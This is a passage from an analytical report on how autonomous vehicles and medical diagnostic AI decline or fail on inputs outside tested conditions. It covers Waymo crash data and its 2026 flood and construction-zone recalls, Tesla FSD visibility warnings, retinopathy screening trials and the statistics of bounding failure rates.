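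A more basic objection is that Waymo does its own calculations and, as TechSpot points out, produced even the peer-reviewed studies. The best independent check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and period, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, based on 64 driverless crashes. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) described the study as some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers.

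Insurance claims also support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which resulted in nine property damage claims and two injury claims. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers, and 86% and 90% lower than those for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids.

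Waymo's figures show the largest reduction in crashes in San Francisco and the smallest in Los Angeles, whereas IIHS found 71% fewer crashes in Los Angeles but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. IIHS counted less serious crashes and covered a different period, so the figures need not match. The size of the reduction also depends on the human benchmark. If Waymo's cars spend most of their time on San Francisco's busiest streets, weighting the benchmark towards those streets raises the city's human crash rate. The percentage reduction for a single city is therefore less reliable than the overall result.

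Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its highest rate in the table is about 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers.

### What an average leaves out

This is strong evidence for claim A, that the system performs well on the inputs it accepts in tested conditions. It applies to the mix of streets, traffic and weather in those 271 million miles. Even that much driving gives little information about a hazard that is rare in that mix.

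Suppose a robotaxi meets a flooded fast road once every 10 million miles. The whole record would then include about 27 such encounters. If the car drove into the water and somebody was hurt every time, injury crashes would rise from 183 to 210. The reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%, so a complete failure in one condition would hardly show in the average.

Waymo's record in the five areas includes almost no driving in snow, because none of them gets much of it. The record therefore can't show whether its cars would drive well in snow or recognise that they should stop.

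Weather can also distort the comparison. If robotaxis stay parked during a storm while people keep driving, the human figures include crashes from the storm, but the robotaxi figures include no crashes or miles from it. Matching the two groups by location and road type does not remove this difference.

TechSpot reports that, in IIHS's data, a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. The cars may be worse at night than by day, or robotaxis may just do more of their driving at night than human drivers do. Distinguishing between these explanations would require mileage by time of day.

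### Taking the record to a new city

Atlanta comes closest to testing whether Waymo's performance carries over to another city. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) reported no crashes there but did not compare its cars with human drivers because they had driven too few miles. After 5.4 million miles, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and noted that Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns.

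The combined rate in the other cities would have predicted Atlanta's result quite well. The four other areas in the table had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles would have produced about six such crashes, and it had seven. Atlanta's interval is wide because the count is small, but even its upper end is only about a quarter of the human benchmark.

The evidence from Atlanta is much weaker for serious injuries. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, while average drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet only as safe as average drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

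Early results from a city can differ from later ones. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small, and TechSpot reports that Waymo was still testing there at the time. Data from more miles now show a large reduction in injury crashes in Austin. The early result may have been due to chance, or the cars may have improved.

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has driven in a new city at all. In the classical method that Jang describes, the insurer estimates a city's crash rate by combining the city's own record with the average for all cities. The city's own record gets the weight

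$$Z = \frac{w}{w + K}$$

where w is the amount of driving in the city and K is larger when crash counts are noisier or when cities differ less from one another. If Z is 0.4, the city's own rate is 5 and the average is 10, the estimate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. A new city has a w of zero, so its estimate is simply the average of the others. A Boston winter would get the same estimate as a Phoenix summer.

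Jang tried to improve on this using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The estimates gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so they relied more on the pooled data. Pooling also predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately, which suggests that part of the record carries over from one city to another.

But four cities give little evidence of how much cities vary. With a standard starting assumption about that variation, Jang's predictions for hypothetical new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Jang therefore adopted a tighter assumption, and the narrower range depends partly on that choice. Jang also built a measure of similarity between cities, based on features such as road layout and pedestrian numbers, so that a new city's estimate would draw mainly on cities like it. The benefit of this measure would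 be detectable only with about 12 cities.

Each software update may also change how the cars drive. Jang notes that software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse on San Francisco's denser ones. An insurer who wants a rate for one version in one city therefore has far fewer than 116 million miles to work with.

### The floods of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

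Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles in the driverless fleet because they shared the same software.

The restrictions were an interim measure. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required the company to file an amended report describing it.

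On 20 May, a month after every affected vehicle had received the restrictions, a journalist in Atlanta took a Waymo that repeatedly drove into flooded streets and left her stranded. Videos from that week's storms showed another Waymo stalled with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It told AccuWeather that it was refining its procedures for heavy rain and limiting access to areas at risk of flash floods.

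On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News.

These events may not have affected the injury statistics. San Antonio is not among the five areas in Waymo's comparison, and stranding a passenger in water without injuring anyone does not count as an injury crash. Atlanta therefore provides both the best evidence that Waymo's ordinary driving carries over to a new city and a clear case of its failing to handle floods.

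### Recognising a hazard and responding to it

The San Antonio car recognised at least a possible hazard but responded wrongly, so a better flood detector would not necessarily have helped. If a car recognises 95% of dangerous floods but stops at only 60% of those it recognises, it stops at only 57% of dangerous floods. A test of the detector alone would give a figure of 95%.

The cause of the Atlanta failures is less clear. The cars may have mistaken deep water for shallow, or recognised the danger and carried on, as in San Antonio. The interim restrictions may also have been too narrow. They were meant to keep cars off faster roads at risk of flooding, so they might not have covered a slower street that flooded. A restriction based on forecasts can fail when rain falls somewhere unexpected.

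During the same months, Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones involved failures of both recognition and response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix failed to recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures.

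On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

| Event | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, 20 April | Detected water it might not be able to cross | Slowed but continued |
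| Phoenix ramp closures, 11 and 19 April | Failed to recognise closure signs | Drove into planned construction zones |
| Bay Area construction, 18 May | May have failed to recognise the zone | Drove between cones, possibly to avoid other hazards |
| Atlanta floods, May | Unclear | Drove into water, and at least one car stalled |

The new software addresses both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

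The Phoenix fixes did not prevent the events in the Bay Area a month later. A planned closure can go on a map before the car sets out, which makes it an observable boundary, but the car may have to recognise cones around roadworks on the spot. Fixing a boundary after one failure is weak evidence that it will prevent a slightly different failure.

Phoenix is also the city where Waymo has driven the most miles, but driving many miles in a city does not mean driving in every condition there. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes the freeways where these failures happened.

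The six-city pause was a cruder restriction than the earlier ones. It did not rely on a car to judge how deep the water was, but it probably cancelled many trips that the cars could have made safely, since AccuWeather reports that Waymo cars can drive in heavy rain. A pause also produces no evidence about driving in floods. If Waymo's record in wet cities improves because it parks its cars during storms, that will not show that the cars handle water better.

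### Tesla's warning of poor visibility

In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the fallback is instead the driver. FSD is a driver-assistance system that can steer and brake, but a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to sense the road, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust makes them unreliable and to warn the driver.

NHTSA began looking into the warning software in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD lost track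 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This is the problem described in the first section, where the gate and the predictor depend on the same input. Glare can stop the cameras from showing the car ahead, and the warning software then has to detect from the same cameras that something is missing. A late warning may be no better than none, because a driver who has been relying on the system needs time to understand what has gone wrong, and at 65 mph the car travels about 95 feet every second.

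Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. Based on the available data, NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated software. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting prevents glare from degrading camera performance. If so, the system would have less need to refuse in glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and for Tesla's assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

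In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also began examining six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective, and the agency's letters refer to an "alleged defect".

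The questions that NHTSA sent in July would give a much better picture of the gate than the crashes do. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla to describe:

- the visibility conditions in which FSD recognises a problem and keeps driving;
- those in which it recognises a problem and hands control to the driver;
- those that it cannot recognise;
- the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the warning and the handover.

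In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer parts of eight questions, including those about photon counting and about the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Stops that cause harm or block the road

Even when a vehicle should stop driving, the way it stops can be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed in place.

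Pulling over is often a good fallback. After a minor bump, for example, it clears the lane and protects the passengers. But it was the worst available choice with a person under the car. The car had to recognise what kind of crash it had been in to choose between pulling over and staying put, and it failed to do so. A fallback can therefore depend on recognising unusual conditions as much as the gate that confines the car to approved conditions does, and a test that ends when the vehicle first stops does not cover the fallback.

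A car that stops in traffic blocks the road for ambulances and other drivers, whether the stop is a designed response or a breakdown. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo cars halted in the middle of San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025, and that at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026.

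Stopping is a worse fallback when many cars do it at once for the same reason. One stopped car is usually a minor nuisance, so testing vehicles singly can make this fallback look safe. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs a remote worker's help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. On average, five workers are busy at a time. If a power cut makes every car ask for help once every ten minutes, the company needs 300 workers. With fewer, requests pile up and the cars wait in the road.

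Companies can reduce this risk by preparing for the whole fleet to need help at once, or by taking the cars off the road early. Stopping service before a forecast storm leaves cars in depots or parking spaces instead of in traffic, but companies cannot do this before an unexpected power cut.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

The incidents show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Estimating how often Waymo's cars drive into floodwater when they meet it would require knowing how many times they stopped or turned round instead. A correct refusal rarely causes a crash or makes the news, so it usually leaves no incident report. The failures in San Antonio and Atlanta could have come from ten encounters with deep water or from 10,000, which would imply very different failure rates.

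The recall figure of 3,791 is the number of vehicles with the same software, not the number that entered a flood. The nine Tesla crashes may be an undercount, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes.

An incident rate is meaningful only if the incidents and the mileage cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and found 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and some happened outside California, where the study had no mileage. The paper advises caution about the comparison. It found no clear trend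 over time in the number of incidents or the rate.

IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from companies other than Waymo, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage for those vehicles. According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), IIHS concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for driverless vehicles from all the companies that file federal reports. But a larger share of crashes doesn't necessarily mean a higher crash rate. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only about 17% of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo's rate of these crashes is about half the human rate. Their share is high because Waymo's rates for other crash types are even further below the human rates.

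NHTSA has asked Tesla for its total monthly mileage, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. With that data, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole. A rate for driving in fog or glare would also require the number of miles driven in those conditions. If that number comes only from the warning software, it will omit miles where the software failed to detect the fog or glare.

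## Clinical studies of diagnostic systems that decline cases

When diagnostic software declines a patient, the clinic knows who that patient is, and a doctor can examine them to find out whether they were ill. There is rarely a comparable record when a robotaxi correctly turns back from a flood. Few studies follow declined patients, but those that do let readers calculate how much a system's reported accuracy depends on excluding them.

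Medical AI has two main kinds of restriction. Regulators approve a system for a particular group of patients and a particular use, and developers build in a check that declines images too poor to read or cases too uncertain to call. IDx-DR has both. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A receptionist can check these conditions against a patient's records, but the software has to detect whether a photograph is good enough to read.

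The approved use also limits which diseases the system looks for. In the trial described below, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The system wasn't designed to detect this and did not flag six of them. It doesn't decline an eye for having another disease, so a patient could easily take "no retinopathy detected" to mean that their eyes are healthy.

### The IDx-DR trial

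In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites in 2017, with funding from its maker. The results helped it become the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took four photographs of each patient. The software checked the field of view, focus, colour and exposure. If it rejected the photographs, the staff could make up to three attempts, then widen the pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. Expert photographers separately took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded them.

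The reading centre graded 852 patients, and the software gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). It identified 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less selected patients, less practised photographers, and a stricter reference standard that covered more than twice as much of the retina.

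The 96.1% coverage depended heavily on retaking photographs. Only 64.7% of patients completed them at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed eye drops.

### Putting declined patients back in the denominator

The reading centre also graded the 33 patients whom the software declined and found that ten had the disease. The published sensitivity and specificity exclude all 33. The table shows the effect of including them. It uses raw counts, so its results differ slightly from the published percentages, which come from a statistical model.

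| Treatment of the 33 declined patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as not referred | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| Counted as referred | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

Which row applies depends on what happens to the patients the system declines. If they all see an eye specialist, the specialists find ten more people with the disease, but 23 of the appointments are unnecessary. If none of them follows up, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% goal.

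Another 40 patients had no reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that the system's sensitivity would have been 80.7% if it had been wrong about all of them, but this figure still leaves out the 33 patients whose cases the system declined.

The changes in the table are small because the software declined so few people. In general, let a be the share of diseased patients whom a system accepts, s its sensitivity among them, and r the share of declined diseased patients whose disease the fallback finds. Then

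$$\text{sensitivity over all patients} = a\,s + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a system declines 200 patients and finds 90% of the disease among the rest. If the declined patients have the average disease rate, they include 40 of the 200 diseased patients, and the system finds 144 of the other 160, or 72% of all 200. If they have twice the average rate, they include 80, and the system finds 108 of the other 120, or 54% of all 200. The reported sensitivity is 90% in both cases. A fallback that finds 80% of the disease among the declined patients would raise the two totals to 88% and 86%, so a good fallback matters more here than the disease rate among the declined patients.

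This calculation is impossible for many studies because the researchers removed unusable images before the test. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) started with 7,454 photographs from a hospital screening programme and kept the 7,195 that clinic staff had rated as gradable. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (2025) excluded technically inadequate chest X-rays. Such tests support claim A for clean images but provide no evidence about the gate.

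### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tried a different retinopathy system in 11 Thai clinics, where its researchers observed and interviewed nurses over eight months. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe a tension between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could provide.

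Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a set standard, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the system had to upload each image first. One nurse said her clinic had been able to screen only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

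This rejection rate is not directly comparable with the 4% of patients whom IDx-DR declined in its trial. The systems are different, and this rate is a percentage of images, whereas the IDx-DR figure is a percentage of patients after as many as six attempts. The contrast illustrates how working conditions can affect coverage, but it does not measure the effect.

When the system rejected an image, the patient was sent to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images.

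Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and this shortage was a main reason to use AI. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or 2.7 million, every year. If the system had declined a fifth of those patients, each specialist would have received 2,700 extra referrals a year, or about 11 per working day.

Google's researchers responded by changing what happened to rejected images. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patients' medical records and referred only the patients who needed it. This spared some patients a journey without any change to the diagnostic model or the filter that rejected images.

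A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines those with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so it does not show how often the system refused.

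### IDx-DR without retakes

A newer study of IDx-DR itself is more comparable to the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's use on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. To imitate a busy clinic, the staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. The patients were 8 to 92 years old, and at least 100 had already had retinal laser treatment, so many fell outside the group for which the FDA had authorised the system.

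The software gave a result for 63.4% of the patients. It rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, and the staff could not obtain a full set for the remaining 10.5%. The 63.4% is close to the 64.7% of trial patients who completed the photographs at the first attempt. This suggests that retakes and eye drops explain most of the trial's higher coverage, although the two groups of patients differed in other ways.

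Coverage also depended on the photographer and the camera. One nurse failed to obtain images from 15.8% of her patients and another from 3.3% of hers. With one of the two camera models, staff had no usable set of images for 40% of 47 patients. Although nobody had changed the software's quality threshold, the share of a medical student's patients who were rejected fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

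Eye specialists examined all but 18 of the 875 patients, whether or not the software had given a result. Among patients with a result, the software's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4%, which the published figures imply was 34 of 36 cases. But the specialists found severe disease in the right eyes of 68 patients, so there were at least 68 severe cases, and the software identified at most half of them. Nearly all of the others had no result.

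The patients without a result were sicker than the rest. At least 10% of them had severe retinopathy, compared with 6.7% of those with a result. Their mean age was above 60, compared with 46. Cataracts, small pupils and the disease itself made the retina harder to photograph. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a result.

The software's quality check seems to have worked fairly well. It rejected some photographs that ophthalmologists could read, about 5% of the total, and accepted another 3% that they found unreadable. Most of its refusals were therefore justified, and a lower quality threshold would probably not have recovered many patients. A clinic that referred everyone without a result would have caught the severe cases among them, but it would have referred 37% of its patients in addition to any the software flagged for disease.

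In the US trial, the excluded patients also differed from the rest. Of the 73 who completed the trial but were left out of the accuracy figures, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple test on those two counts suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The software did not necessarily cause this difference, since 40 of the 73 were left out only because they had no reference grading.

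### Reporting only the normal chest X-rays

Another kind of system reports high-confidence cases and leaves the rest to a doctor. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals for software that would report normal chest X-rays with no human check, which UK law currently prohibits. Radiologists would read everything else.

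For such a system, specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it reports by itself, and sensitivity is the share of abnormal ones that it passes to a radiologist. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities from 28% to 67%. The error rate on accepted inputs also depends on the share of a hospital's X-rays that are abnormal, so it can't be calculated from these figures alone. The next table assumes a sensitivity of exactly 99%.

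| Abnormal X-rays at the hospital | Specificity | Coverage | Error on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 34.0% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 28% | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 67% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 28% | 6.4% | 12.5% |

At a hospital with sicker patients, the system would report a smaller share of X-rays and have a higher error rate on those it reported, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They may not stay the same, since Nash and colleagues note that some studies found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. Researchers also disagree about whether an X-ray with minor, long-standing changes counts as normal, which affects how many X-rays a system can report.

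Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, tested a commercial system called TRIA at a São Paulo teaching hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The system's maker funded the study. TRIA sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read urgent ones first, and it does not decline any cases. On 568 normal and 477 abnormal X-rays, its best version had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 86.1%. About 74 of the 563 X-rays that version called normal (13%) were abnormal, and a hospital using it to report normal X-rays unchecked would have missed them. Versions with sensitivities above 92% had specificities below 69%.

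The researchers chose the best version's threshold using the same X-rays on which they tested it, so the test can't show whether a threshold chosen elsewhere would work at a new hospital. They also tested a version that imitated the commercial product, with cut-offs fixed in advance, and it was significantly less accurate. The preset cut-offs may have suited the new hospital poorly, but the two versions also combined the system's scores differently, which may explain some of the gap. In the tissue-image experiment described earlier, a gate did worse at a new hospital, which is another reason not to assume that a threshold will carry over.

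Researchers studying other kinds of screening often report how much work is saved by dividing it between AI and radiologists. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (2025) simulated four ways to share liver cancer screening, the best of which cut radiologists' workload by 54.5%. In that arrangement, radiologists reviewed the images that the AI had judged clear, the reverse of what has been proposed for chest X-rays, so an unchecked mistake would more often send a healthy person for further tests than miss a cancer. The paper also cites a mammography study in which AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44.3%. That saving does not show how many cancers were among the mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk, or whether the same threshold would work at another hospital.

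Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that a system classifies as normal, they stop finding its mistakes in them. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample, which would have to be large to detect a change in the error rate reliably. If a system reports 10,000 X-rays as normal with an error rate of 1.5%, and radiologists re-read 200 of them, they would expect to find three mistakes. If the error rate doubled, they would expect six, but they would find six or more about one time in 12 even if the rate had not changed.

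## The evidence a claim about untested conditions needs

When radiologists re-read a sample of X-rays, they learn how X-ray-reading software performs at their own hospital. Its developer may want to claim that it would also work at hospitals where nobody has tried it, or would at least decline the cases it can't read. No test can show this directly, because a condition is no longer untested once somebody tests it. The developer can only test the software under conditions that are new to it and argue that future conditions will be similar enough.

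### What each claim requires

Claim B is that the system is as accurate on the inputs it accepts in new conditions as on those it accepts in tested conditions. The most direct evidence comes from running the system on labelled inputs from new conditions, checking its answers and counting how many inputs it refuses. Unlabelled inputs may be enough if the developer can justify the assumptions behind PQ learning. A system that refuses most inputs can leave too few answers to judge its accuracy. If a gate refuses 980 of 1,000 foggy images and the system gets the other 20 right, its error rate on accepted foggy images could still be as high as 14%.

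Claim C is that the gate will refuse what the predictor cannot handle. To test it, the developer has to run the predictor with the gate switched off, find its mistakes, and count how many the gate would have refused. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why this is difficult on the road. Its example is a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that was right, but if it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. An analyst then has to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the model used.

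In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow setting and gets four wrong, missing two dangers and raising two false alarms. Its error rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, it missed 2% of the dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell this monitor from one with four false alarms and no misses. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such coarse logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

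Claim D concerns how well the predictor would do without the gate, so the ungated test for claim C also provides evidence for claim D. Helpful-only versions of language models provide such evidence, as do eye examinations of patients whom the software declined. Sending a robotaxi into a flood to test it would be too dangerous, so much of the evidence for vehicles has to come from closed tracks and simulation.

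### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that a test ends without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate above 1% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

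Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

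Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but the comparison is not fair because their calculation is for cars that can drive wherever and whenever people do. They note that more restricted cars need a different human benchmark. If people driving on a restricted car's streets had half the national death rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

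A bound estimated from held-out data covers only the conditions sampled, so 275 million miles of driving in dry weather would not reduce the uncertainty about how a vehicle performs in snow.

### Counting kinds of condition

Suppose a developer tests a gate on 10,000 independently collected foggy images and it makes no mistakes. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such images is below 0.03%. But if the developer wants to claim that the gate catches new kinds of condition, each kind of condition counts as one trial, so the 10,000 foggy images together are a single trial.

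The table shows the largest share of new kinds that the gate might fail on, at 95% confidence, after passing every kind in the test. Passing a kind might mean refusing at least 95% of the inputs that the predictor would get wrong.

| Kinds tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share of kinds it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Few of the experiments described so far would meet more than the first few requirements in this table. Yunis and colleagues reserved two unlisted categories of request for each final test, and Rabanser and Papernot used a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage.

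Counting 10,000 images as one trial is exactly right only if the gate treats every image of a kind in the same way. Survey statisticians have a formula for less extreme cases. If a test has k kinds with m images each, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a kind (from 0 to 1), the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent images for estimating the average error rate across kinds. With ten kinds, 10,000 images of each and a ρ of 0.3, the 100,000 images are worth about 33. Collecting a million images of each kind would still leave the figure at about 33, whereas adding ten more kinds would double it.

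*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) also treats whole domains as the unit of sampling, and studies how many randomly sampled domains a learner needs data from to do reasonably well on every domain in a family. Real tests rarely use random samples of domains. Developers test conditions they have thought of, such as fog, and probably designed the gate with those conditions in mind. It would be better for people outside the team to choose the kinds of conditions after the developer has finalized the gate, perhaps from accident reports or another operator's logs. Their choices would still not be a random sample, so the bounds in the table are optimistic if the choices leave out the hardest kinds.

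People also have to decide what counts as a kind. Night-time fog could be a separate kind or just more fog. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) shows how this choice affects estimates of how often new kinds will appear. It builds on Good–Turing estimation, which biologists have used to study unseen species. The chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a delivery robot has made 2,000 trips and 40 kinds of condition came up only once, about 2% of future trips will involve a new kind. If the operator splits rain into light and heavy, by day and by night, and finds 100 kinds that came up only once, the estimate rises to 5%.

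This estimate is useful even if nobody knows how the robot handles new conditions, because a robot that failed in every new kind of condition would fail for that reason on only about 2% of trips. The estimate holds only while the robot keeps working in the same sort of place, and it gives little information about kinds of condition that came up once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore extends the calculation to kinds with too few observations to support a judgement. *CUBICS* (2026) takes a related approach to road vehicles by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. This shows the wide uncertainty in situations with little evidence, which a single rate per mile would hide.

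### Safety cases

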